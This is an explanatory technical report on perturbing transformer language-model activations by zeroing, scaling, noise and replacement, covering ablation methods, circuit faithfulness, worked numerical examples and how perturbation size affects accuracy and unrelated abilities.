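# Zeroing, scaling and adding noise to language model activations: effects on behaviour and on unrelated abilities

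## What is an activation, and how can it be perturbed?

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that a language model computes on the way from input to output. Unlike weights, which are learned in training and stay the same for every input, activations are computed anew each time the model runs. A researcher can therefore interrupt the computation at a chosen point, change an activation and let the model continue from the changed value. The simplest changes are setting the activation to zero, multiplying it by a factor and adding random noise to it, none of which requires further training.

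*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, distinguishes perturbing activations for diagnosis, to test whether a component causes a behaviour, from perturbing them for control, to change the behaviour. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but a diagnostic perturbation can badly damage the model as long as the damage is informative, while a perturbation for control has to leave the rest of the model usable.

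Removing a component is usually called ablation, a term from biology that Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers now use permanent ablation, or pruning, to make models smaller. Ablation resembles lesion studies, which infer what a brain region does from the abilities lost when it is damaged. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses varying amounts of noise in a model's weights as a counterpart to the brain damage that causes aphasia, the loss of language.

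### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which later parts of the model add their results. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

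Each layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers call it a feed-forward network). If x is a token's residual stream on entering the layer, A the attention block's output and M the MLP block's output, the stream goes through these stages:

x → x + A → x + A + M

Both blocks only add. Zeroing a block's output deletes one term from a sum and leaves everything that earlier layers contributed in place.

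An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For the current token, each head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It then uses these weights to sum vectors derived from the tokens' residual streams, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Only heads carry information from one token to another. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer are independent and additive, so removing one doesn't change the outputs of the other heads in that layer.

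The MLP block treats each token separately. It is made of neurons, a word that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve for the values that come out of the block's non-linear function. Neuron i has a vector of input weights, wᵢ, and a vector of output weights, vᵢ. The model takes the dot product of the input weights with the stream and applies a function g to it (ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into zero). The result is a single number, the neuron's activation nᵢ = g(wᵢ · x), and the block's output is the sum

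MLP(x) = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + nₖvₖ

A neuron thus contributes a fixed direction, vᵢ, in an amount that depends on the text. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) interprets wᵢ as the key to a memory and vᵢ as the stored value. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Some models add a constant vector, called a bias, to the sum, as in the formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The bias remains even when every activation is zero. Many recent models also use a gated MLP, in which each activation is the product of two terms, one of them passed through g. The output is still a sum of activations times output weights, so perturbing a neuron works the same way.

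The model normalises the stream before each block and again before the output. In RMSNorm, a common method, it divides the stream vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Because every entry is divided by the same number, a perturbation that makes the vector longer also shrinks the rest of what the next block receives.

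After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalised stream by a matrix called the unembedding to get one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. To generate text, the model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

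### The basic operations

Programmers usually implement a perturbation as a forward hook, a function that runs as soon as a chosen part of the model has produced its output and can replace that output. The change leaves earlier layers as they were and passes to later layers and, through the attention heads, to later tokens. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) writes this in a notation from causal inference, do(A = ã), which means that component A takes the value ã whatever its inputs are, and the rest of the network computes as normal.

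With a for the original activation and a′ for the perturbed one, the operations are:

- Zeroing: a′ = 0.
- Scaling: a′ = αa. A scaling factor α below 1 weakens the activation and one above 1 amplifies it.
- Noise: a′ = a + ε, where ε is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level.
- Replacement: a′ = r, where r might be the activation's average over a dataset or its value on another text.

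Zeroing is the special case of scaling with α = 0, and also of replacement with r = 0. Dropout, a training technique, combines random zeroing with scaling. It sets each entry of a vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, which keeps the average value the same. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) compared dropout with Gaussian noise by applying each to the output of every attention and MLP block, just before that output joined the residual stream.

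Other operations change a vector along one direction only. Directional ablation removes the part of a vector that lies along a direction d of length 1, so that a′ = a − (a · d)d. Clamping sets the strength of one feature of a sparse autoencoder to a fixed value. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that re-expresses an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Steering adds a multiple of a fixed vector v to an activation in the residual stream, so that a′ = a + αv. This differs from scaling, where α multiplies the activation itself.

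### Target, operation and duration

A perturbation is defined by both its operation and its target. The target can be a neuron, an attention head, a block, a whole layer or a direction in the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues warn that even a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, in which case ablating or scaling it disturbs all of them.

The duration of perturbations varies just as much. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), a steering experiment, adds a vector at one of ten candidate tokens. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), also on steering, applies its vectors at every token position and again at every step of generation. Studies of neurons tend to use lasting perturbations. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, weakened neurons that respond to toxic sentences, and Gao,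 Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, rescaled neurons whose activity predicts false answers.

| Work | Target | Operation | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | selected neurons | scaling, α from 0 to 3 | every token |
| Suau and colleagues | selected neurons | zeroing, or scaling with α between 0 and 1 | every token |
| McGrath and colleagues | one attention or MLP block | replacement with a value from another prompt | last token of the prompt |
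| Fornasiere and colleagues | all attention and MLP blocks | dropout or noise | tokens of one sentence |
| *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* | residual stream | added vector (steering) | one token |
| *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* | residual stream at three layers | added vector (steering) | every token |

Changing an activation at a single token can affect everything after it, because attention heads carry information from that token to later ones. A lasting perturbation has a broader effect, because the model generates each new token with the altered component and takes the resulting text as input.

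### A two-neuron example

Take a residual stream of two numbers, x = (1, 1), and an MLP block with two ReLU neurons. Neuron 1 has input weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, 0). Neuron 2 has input weights (2, −1) and output weights (−1, 2). Their activations are 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 − 1 = 1, so the block's output is

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 2) = (1, 2)

and the stream becomes (1, 1) + (1, 2) = (2, 3). Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, and that the two numbers in the stream are their logits. Perturbing neuron 2 then gives the following results.

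| Neuron 2 | MLP output | Stream afterwards | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged (α = 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 3) | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| zeroed (α = 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| doubled (α = 2) | (0, 4) | (1, 5) | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Zeroing the neuron reverses the prediction, but so does scaling it by any α below 2/3, because the logit of B exceeds that of A by 3α − 2. A model that always chose the likelier token would therefore behave the same at α = 0.5 as at α = 0. With normalisation, changing one neuron would also affect the contributions of others. For example, doubling neuron 2 raises the root mean square of the stream from 2.55 to 3.61, so RMSNorm would reduce neuron 1's contribution to 71% of its former size.

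### Scaling a neuron is editing its weights

In the example, doubling neuron 2's activation produced the contribution 2 × (−1, 2). Leaving the activation at 1 and doubling the output weights to (−2, 4) produces exactly the same vector. The general rule is

(αnᵢ)vᵢ = nᵢ(αvᵢ)

and it holds for every input, because a neuron's activation reaches the rest of the model only through its output weights. Zeroing a neuron at every token therefore equals setting its output weights to zero, which is pruning under another name. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) lists the removal of a unit's weights and their replacement with zeros as separate methods, but notes that both eliminate the unit's function entirely. The same reasoning covers an attention head and its output matrix.

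The equivalence holds only if the factor is the same at every token. No fixed edit of the weights can reproduce a hook that acts on only one sentence or draws fresh noise each time. The result can also depend on whether the scaling happens before or after the non-linear function. Suau and colleagues scale the value before it enters the function, and make the change permanent by multiplying the neuron's input weights and bias by α. This gives the same result as scaling afterwards if the function is ReLU and α is positive, but generally not if the function is smoother.

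Gao and colleagues argue that α measures a neuron's influence. They define a neuron's contribution as the length of its vector nᵢvᵢ divided by the length of the block's whole output. Scaling multiplies the numerator by α and barely changes the denominator when the neuron is one among thousands, so the contribution grows roughly in proportion to α. This approximation requires the neuron's contribution to be small. In the two-neuron example, doubling neuron 2 raises its contribution from 1 to only 1.12, and scaling a large group of neurons together could break the proportionality in the same way.

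### Measuring the effect

The measure of the intended effect depends on the behaviour. Suau and colleagues used a classifier to score the toxicity of models' completions of a standard set of prompts. Gao and colleagues counted, among other things, how often a model accepted a question's false premise. A change in any other ability or behaviour is an off-target effect, which researchers look for with more general measures.

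Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. It is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always assigned probability 1/10 to the right token would have a perplexity of 10. If B is the true next token in the example, zeroing neuron 2 raises perplexity from 1.4 to 8.4, and doubling it lowers perplexity to 1.02. If the true token is A, doubling the neuron raises perplexity from 3.7 to 56, so the measured effect of a perturbation depends on the test text.

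KL divergence needs no correct answer. It compares the original output probabilities P with the perturbed ones Q, summing over all tokens t in the vocabulary:

KL = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t))

This measure is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the example it is 1.01 for zeroing and 0.51 for doubling, although both shift the gap between the logits by the same amount. It shows how much the predictions have changed, whether or not they have become worse.

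Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly, is closer than perplexity to what users would notice, and the two measures don't always change together. When Suau and colleagues zeroed toxicity-related neurons in Llama 2, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.98 to 7.92 and accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 0.531 to 0.489. Scaling neurons down by individual factors raised perplexity about as much, to 7.96, but left accuracy at 0.529. Zeroing reduced toxicity further, so the choice between the two methods depends on how much the lost accuracy matters.

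Research on steering vectors has examined off-target effects in more detail, and its measures also apply to zeroing, scaling and noise. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) separates capability loss from shifts in output on unrelated prompts, which it tracks with off-target KL divergence. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) point out that a change in behaviour does not show that the effect is specific to the intended concept, and they compare steering vectors with control directions that cause the same off-target KL divergence. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines eleven measures of side effects and reports that some weak steering improved off-target scores, so off-target effects are not always harmful.

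## Does it matter what value an activation is set to?

Setting an activation to zero removes the information it carried about the input, but it also passes a new value to later layers. If a neuron's activation is usually 2, zeroing changes it by 2, perhaps more than any ordinary text would. Later layers, which learned in training to respond to values around 2, also respond to 0, and that response can push the model towards a particular answer.

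Suppose a neuron's activation n is 3 on half of all inputs and 1 on the other half. Later layers use n to choose between tokens A and B, with the logit of A exceeding that of B by 2(n − 2). The probability of A is then 0.88 when n is 3 and 0.12 when n is 1. Zero ablation sets n to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average of 2, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another, randomly chosen input.

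| Method | New value of n | Probability of A where n was 3 | Probability of A where n was 1 | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no ablation | unchanged | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| zero | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.65 |
| mean | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| resample | 3 or 1 | 0.88 or 0.12 | 0.88 or 0.12 | 0.76 |

Zeroing makes B almost certain on every input, a stronger effect than the neuron ever has in normal use. Setting the neuron to its mean makes the two tokens equally likely, while resampling gives it a normal value, but one that favours the wrong token half the time. All three methods remove the same information, because the new value never depends on the current input, yet their effects on the output differ by a factor of five. Accuracy could hide this difference, because a model that always chose the likelier token would agree with the original on half of the inputs after zeroing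 and about half after resampling.

### What each replacement keeps

Zero ablation removes a component's whole contribution, including any part that is the same for every input. Mean ablation keeps that part by setting neuron i to its mean activation m, which has the same effect as removing the neuron and adding the fixed vector mvᵢ to the block's bias.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. What is deleted therefore depends on the dataset. For example, if every input is a sentence that breaks off just before a person's name, the average activation still contains the information that a name comes next. An average over varied text would lose most of that information. Researchers can also compute a separate average for each token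 position, which preserves information about position.

Resampling uses a value that the component produces on some input, whereas the mean may be a value that never occurs, like the 2 in the example. But the resampled value carries information about the wrong input, which can contradict what the rest of the model has computed from the right one. Counterfactual ablation reduces this conflict by taking the value from a nearly identical prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. It needs suitable pairs of prompts, and it leaves in place any information the two prompts share. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, therefore call it a partial ablation. They put added Gaussian noise in the same category, since a noisy activation still depends on the original one.

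*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposed peak ablation, which sets an activation to its most common value. The method sorts recorded activations into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin. If a neuron's activation is 2 on nine of ten inputs and 12 on the tenth, its mean is 3, a value no input produces. Its peak is 2, so peak ablation leaves the activation unchanged on nine of the ten inputs.

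They tested the method on the numbers that an attention head computes just before its output matrix, ablating a random 10% of them at a time until none were left. Most of these numbers clustered around zero, but a minority had one or two peaks elsewhere. When half of all the numbers were ablated in Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. Resampling lowered accuracy much further, to between 17.9% and 27.0%. More natural source text did not help, and in Mistral, activations taken from text written by another language model lowered accuracy more than activations taken from random characters or tokens.

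Peak ablation did not always do the least damage. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, accuracy after ablating 90% of the numbers was 6.4% with peak values and 11.2% with zeros. In an image model, Pochinkov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between peak, mean and zero. This is plausible if most activations centre on zero, since the three values are then nearly the same.

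### Optimal ablation

Instead of choosing a value by rule, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage. For a component of a model M, the optimal constant is

a* = argminₐ E[ L(M(x; a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, and M(x; a) is its output when the component has the fixed value a. L is a loss that compares the two, such as KL divergence, and E is the average over the inputs of a task. There is no direct formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it with gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed.

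Li and Janson measure a component's importance by how much the loss rises when they ablate it, which they call the ablation loss gap. They divide the causes of the gap into two:

- Deletion: the model loses information about the input that it needed.
- Spoofing: the new value inserts false information. The model may then process the input as if it were a different one, or the false information may clash with what other components supply and produce later activations unlike any in training.

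Only deletion shows how much the model relies on the component, so the aim is to keep spoofing as small as possible. The optimal constant, a*, does this better than any other value chosen without regard to the input. If a method draws its replacement at random, as resampling does, its loss is the average of the losses from the constants it draws, which can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. Since a* carries no more information about the input than zero, the mean or a resampled value does, any extra damage from those methods must come from spoofing.

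In the example at the start, the optimal constant is 2, the same as the mean. Deletion therefore accounts for at most 0.33 of the 1.65 that zeroing causes, and spoofing for the other 1.32. The mean and the optimal constant differ if the inputs are unbalanced. If n is 3 on 80% of inputs and 1 on the rest, the mean is 2.6, the peak is 3 and the optimal constant is about 2.5. The average KL divergence is then 0.22 for both the mean and the optimal constant, 0.30 for the peak and 2.57 for zero. The optimal constant now favours A because A is usually the more likely token, so it contains some information about the task, though none about the individual input.

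Li and Janson measured the gap in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a standard test in which a sentence names two people, repeats one name and stops where the other belongs. They ablated each attention head and MLP block separately. They also ranked these components by importance and compared each ranking with the counterfactual ablation ranking. They regard counterfactual ablation as the best earlier method where good prompt pairs exist.

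| Method | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing came from the choice of zero as the value, not from the loss of information. The correlation of 0.590 is arguably more worrying, because it means that zeroing changes how components rank in importance, rather than exaggerating the importance of all of them by the same factor.

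The difference is also large for circuits. A circuit is a small set of model components, and the connections (edges) between them, that researchers believe performs a particular task. To test one, they ablate everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. With circuits of 1,000 edges on the same task, optimal ablation gave a loss 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. The circuits were optimised separately for each method, so these figures compare the best circuit for each.

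Circuits that earlier researchers found by hand also compare better with automatically found ones under optimal ablation. The best automatically found circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual one on the name task, and 42% lower on a task about comparing years. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges than the manual ones had losses 84–85% lower on the name task and 70–84% lower on the years task. Li and Janson take this as evidence that, under the older methods, spoofing by the ablated components had raised the loss of good circuits.

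Another experiment compared noise with an optimal constant as ways to find where GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact, such as a landmark's location. Researchers corrupt the tokens that name the landmark, then restore the original activations of a few layers and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. With noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the probability. With the optimal constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. Around layers 15 to 23, where little seemed to happen, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The optimal constant therefore showed more clearly which layers matter, although it doesn't follow that editing those layers would change the fact.

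The method needs a new optimisation for each task, and for circuits the best constants depend on which other components are missing. It also can't remove spoofing entirely, because a component that always conveys something definite may have no neutral value. Li and Janson acknowledge that the optimised constants might trigger mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task, but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

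### Why zeroing sometimes does less damage than the mean

Miller and colleagues call mean and resample ablation more principled than zeroing, which can push a model far out of distribution. Earlier evidence from image networks favours zeroing. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ablated growing numbers of feature maps in networks that classify small photographs. A feature map is a grid of activations that shows where in an image one pattern appears. Setting the maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting each element to its mean, so Morcos and colleagues used zero in all their other experiments.

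Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, also preferred zeroing neurons to mean ablation, because the results of mean ablation varied too much. They studied reward models, which are language models trained to score responses according to human preferences. In the smallest SmolLM2 model trained on helpfulness, accuracy was 34.2% after mean ablation, with a reported spread of 42.7, and 61.4% after zeroing, with a spread of 1.8.

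Their figures show that zeroing gave more consistent results than mean ablation, but don't show that it did less damage. Across 18 combinations of model and training data, each method left the higher accuracy in nine. Zeroing's consistency is partly a result of the task, which is to pick the better of two responses. Models that can no longer tell the responses apart will all score about 50%, and nine of the zeroed models were within three points of that. Mean ablation left one model with an accuracy of only 6.7%. Lost information alone would not push accuracy so far below guessing, so the ablation either reversed the model's preferences or produced tied scores that the test counted as errors.

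The results for image networks could have a simpler cause. Morcos and colleagues used ReLU, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so zero may well be a unit's most common value. If a unit is 0 on nine images out of ten and 10 on the tenth, its mean is 1. Mean ablation then makes the unit weakly active on the nine images where it should be inactive, while zeroing leaves it unchanged on those nine. Morcos and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they warned that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes would probably harm performance severely.

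Training can also make zero a neutral value. Li and Janson note that a network trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes activations, learns to treat zero as an absence of information from a component. Zero ablation then measures the effect of deleting a component quite accurately. But dropout also tends to spread each computation over many components, which makes any one of them look less important. Dropout is a weaker explanation for the image networks, since Morcos and colleagues describe it only in a separate experiment with simpler networks.

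The number of ablated units might also matter, because setting many units to their means at once can produce a combination as unnatural as setting them all to zero. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Pochinkov and colleagues also ablated large groups, and in Mistral the mean did slightly better than zero.

These findings are consistent if the best value differs between networks. Setting a component to zero or to its mean removes the same information, so whichever does less damage under Li and Janson's measure causes less spoofing in that component. For a ReLU unit that usually outputs zero, the less damaging value may be zero. Language models also contain a few very large, nearly constant activations. Replacing these with their mean does little harm, but setting them to zero does more.

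### When the choice changes the conclusion

Miller and colleagues re-examined the best-known circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small. The usual test of a circuit is its faithfulness, which compares how strongly the ablated model and the full model prefer the correct name:

faithfulness = 100% × (F_correct − F_wrong) / (M_correct − M_wrong)

F is a logit of the model when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and M is the same logit in the full model. The researchers who discovered the circuit had reported 87% faithfulness when they mean-ablated whole components at particular token positions.

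Miller and colleagues varied these choices one at a time. Resampling gave lower scores than the mean, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components. Ablating every token position also lowered the score. Ablating edges raised it substantially, and with the original token positions the median was well above 100%. Some variants scored below 0%, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name above the correct one. Calculating the mean from more prompts also raised the score. A researcher who had started with another of these methods might have trusted the circuit much less or included different edges in it.

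A small artificial model shows how a component can appear essential under one method and irrelevant under another. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. It was compiled from a short program instead of trained, so how it works is known. One edge, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each character. This information is the same in every string, so resampling the edge from another string changes nothing and the edge appears unnecessary. But zeroing the edge removes the position information, which makes the edge appear essential.

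This affected the evaluation of automatic circuit finders. An earlier comparison tested three algorithms that rely on resampling, or an approximation to it, against a list of correct edges based on zeroing, and none recovered the list perfectly. When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges necessary under resampling, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three achieved a perfect score.

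Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation method helps define the question an experiment answers. Zero ablation is suited to studying how GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next, because it removes that prediction along with everything else. If researchers take that prediction for granted and want to study which of two names the model predicts, mean ablation is the better choice.

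Other conclusions hold when the value changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether the circuits for six tasks are specific to those tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. They first set activations to zero, which they describe as an arbitrary value, then repeated the tests with mean activations. The accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits made of neurons, depending on how they selected the neurons.

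Their main finding concerns the specificity gap, which is how much more a task suffers from ablating its own circuit than from ablating other tasks' circuits. With one of their two selection methods, the gap for heads and blocks was negligible under both zeroing (0.7 percentage points) and mean ablation (1.6 points), while the gap for neurons was large under both (29.4 and 36.1 points). The exact size of the gap is less dependable, as the neuron gap in one Llama model rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points.

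Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, made a similar check in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They replaced the activations of the neurons most important for one task with values from an altered version of the problem and measured the effect on other tasks. Setting the activations to their mean or to zero gave similar results.

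One likely reason for this stability is that both studies compare ablations with each other. If a replacement value does extra damage through spoofing, it does so whether the neurons belong to the tested task or another one, so much of the error cancels in the comparison. The error doesn't cancel this way in a faithfulness score, which compares the ablated model with a fixed target of 100% after almost everything outside a small circuit has been replaced.

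## How large is a perturbation, and how much can a model absorb?

Researchers can state the size of a perturbation as the share of neurons, heads or other units they change, as the scaling factor α or as the noise level σ. These all describe the operation. The relative size, η, describes how far the activation moved. It is the length of the change divided by the length of the original vector:

η = ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖

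Here ‖a‖ is the length or norm of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The share of units changed can be a misleading measure of a perturbation's size when some activations are much larger than others. A vector with 99 entries of 1 and one entry of 30 has length 31.6. Zeroing ten of the small entries gives η = 0.10, but zeroing only the large one gives η = 0.95. In a language model, changing just one of the few very large activations can break the model.

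Scaling a whole vector a by α changes it by (α − 1)a, so η = |α − 1|, and zeroing and doubling both give η = 1. The value of η also depends on which vector is measured, so it means little unless the researcher says where in the model it applies. In the two-neuron example, zeroing neuron 2 changed the MLP block's output by (1, −2). This change is as long as the output itself, so η is 1 for the block's output, but 0.62 for the residual stream after the block.

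### Converting noise and dropout to relative size

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to each of a vector's d entries. The squared length of the noise averages dσ², so its length is about σ√d. When d is large, this length varies little from one draw to the next. With 768 entries, its standard deviation is under 3% of its mean.

GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 numbers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical length of its activations after the first layer at about 56. Noise with σ = 1 has a length of about √768 = 27.7, so η, the noise's length divided by the activation's, is 0.49. An η of 0.2 would require σ = 0.40.

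Noise with the same standard deviation σ is a larger perturbation in a wider model, unless the activations are longer too. For example, the residual stream has 896 dimensions in Qwen2-0.5B and 3,584 in Qwen2-7B, so the same σ produces a noise vector twice as long in the larger model.

For dropout, consider one entry with value a. With probability p it becomes zero, a change of −a. Otherwise it becomes a/(1 − p), a change of ap/(1 − p). The average squared change is

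pa² + (1 − p) × a²p²/(1 − p)² = a² × p/(1 − p)

Summing over all entries and taking the square root gives η ≈ √(p/(1 − p)). Dropping 10% of entries gives η = 0.33, and dropping half gives η = 1.

The relative size of the noise, η, also determines how far it turns an activation. In high dimensions a random vector is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so the activation and the noise form the perpendicular sides of a right-angled triangle, and the activation turns by an angle θ with tan θ = η. Noise with η = 0.2 turns it by about 11 degrees and lengthens it by only 2%. The formula also holds for dropout.

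| Relative size η | Angle turned | Dropout rate p | σ in GPT-2 small, after the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1% | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 11° | 4% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 20% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 45° | 50% | 2.02 |
| 2 | 63° | 80% | 4.04 |

Perturbations in the same row move the activation equally far but can do different amounts of damage. Gaussian noise changes every entry by a similar amount, whereas dropout changes large entries most. If a few entries account for most of a vector's length, the effect of dropout also depends heavily on whether it drops them.

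### Length matters less than direction

Doubling the whole residual stream has η = 1, the same as noise that turns it by 45 degrees. But doubling doesn't change the input to the next block, because RMSNorm divides the stream by its root mean square, which has also doubled. For example, a stream of (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54 and a stream of (6, 8) has one of 7.07, so both become (0.85, 1.13) before RMSNorm applies its learned constants. The same holds for scaling by any positive α, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that many models add to prevent division by zero.

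The scaling does affect the stream after the block. If the block's output is (2, −1), the stream becomes (5, 3) normally and (8, 7) after doubling. The block turns the normal stream by 22 degrees but the doubled one by only 12. Scaling up the stream therefore weakens the influence of every later block relative to what the stream already contains, even though the first of those blocks produces the same output.

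Normalisation also explains why many experiments measure perturbations as angles. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, point out that normalisation keeps activations close to the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. Researchers can rotate an activation without changing its length. A rotation by θ has a relative size of 2 sin(θ/2), which is close to tan θ for small angles but smaller for large ones.

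### Why a dose does not carry over between models

Research on steering vectors shows that a perturbation of the same absolute size can be large for one model and small for another. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) added vectors for broad categories of disease to the residual stream while models wrote diagnoses for 1,624 hospital discharge notes. To find each model's natural scale, they measured the difference in activations between disease categories at the steered layer. The median length of this difference was 18.1 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B-it, about 37 times as large.

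A dose that steered the Qwen model was only about 0.02 times the natural difference in Gemma. It had practically no effect there, changing 13 of Gemma's 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random vector of the same length. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues set the dose to 0.55 times the natural difference, 118 answers changed. The share of correct diagnoses rose by 1.2 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the benefit of the larger dose is uncertain.

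They recommend reporting how many outputs changed at all. Otherwise, when a perturbation was too small, readers could mistake the lack of effect for evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

Models also differed in a multiple-choice version of the task, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested doses of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The best dose was 3 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and 30 in Qwen3-8B-Base. In all six Gemma models it was 100, the largest tested, so the best possible dose may be higher. In a separate comparison, a dose of 30 raised the probability of the right answer by 0.038 in Qwen3-8B-Base and lowered it by 0.053 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP networks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that perturbations easily disrupt this routing.

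Activation lengths also differ between layers of a single model, since the residual stream usually grows as blocks add to it. The disease-category signal in Qwen3-8B-Base grew 130-fold from the first layer to the last. Tokens in the same layer can also have activations of different lengths. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, therefore set the steering vector's length to a fixed multiple of each token's activation length, which keeps η constant.

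A perturbation can be small relative to an activation's length but large relative to the natural differences between activations. Suppose every activation has a constant part of length 50 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 10 that depends on the text. The whole vector then has a length of about 51. A change of length 10 has an η of about 0.2, but it is as long as the whole part that depends on the text. In GPT-2 small, Giglemiani and colleagues found an average distance of about 40 between activations from different texts, or 0.7 of the typical length. A perturbation of that relative size in the right direction would therefore be enough to replace one text's activation with another's.

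### How accuracy falls as noise increases

Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, measured a dose-response curve for noise. Their method takes the final-layer activation of a prompt's last token and feeds it back into the model as if it were the next token's embedding. The model repeats this for up to eight steps before it writes an answer. They added Gaussian noise to the first of these activations and set the noise's length as a multiple of the activation's length. They call this multiple σ, which is the same quantity as η in this report.

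The study used five models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned Mixtral, gpt-oss-20B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It tested them on 1,000 questions sampled from each of GSM8K (school mathematics problems), GSM-Symbolic (variants of those problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects).

Jerge and Evans varied η from 0 to 50. At 0.2, accuracy was still within 2–5% of normal. At higher values it fell steeply and then levelled off near the score expected from guessing. For every model, an S-shaped curve accounted for at least 94% of the variation in accuracy (R² ≥ 0.94).

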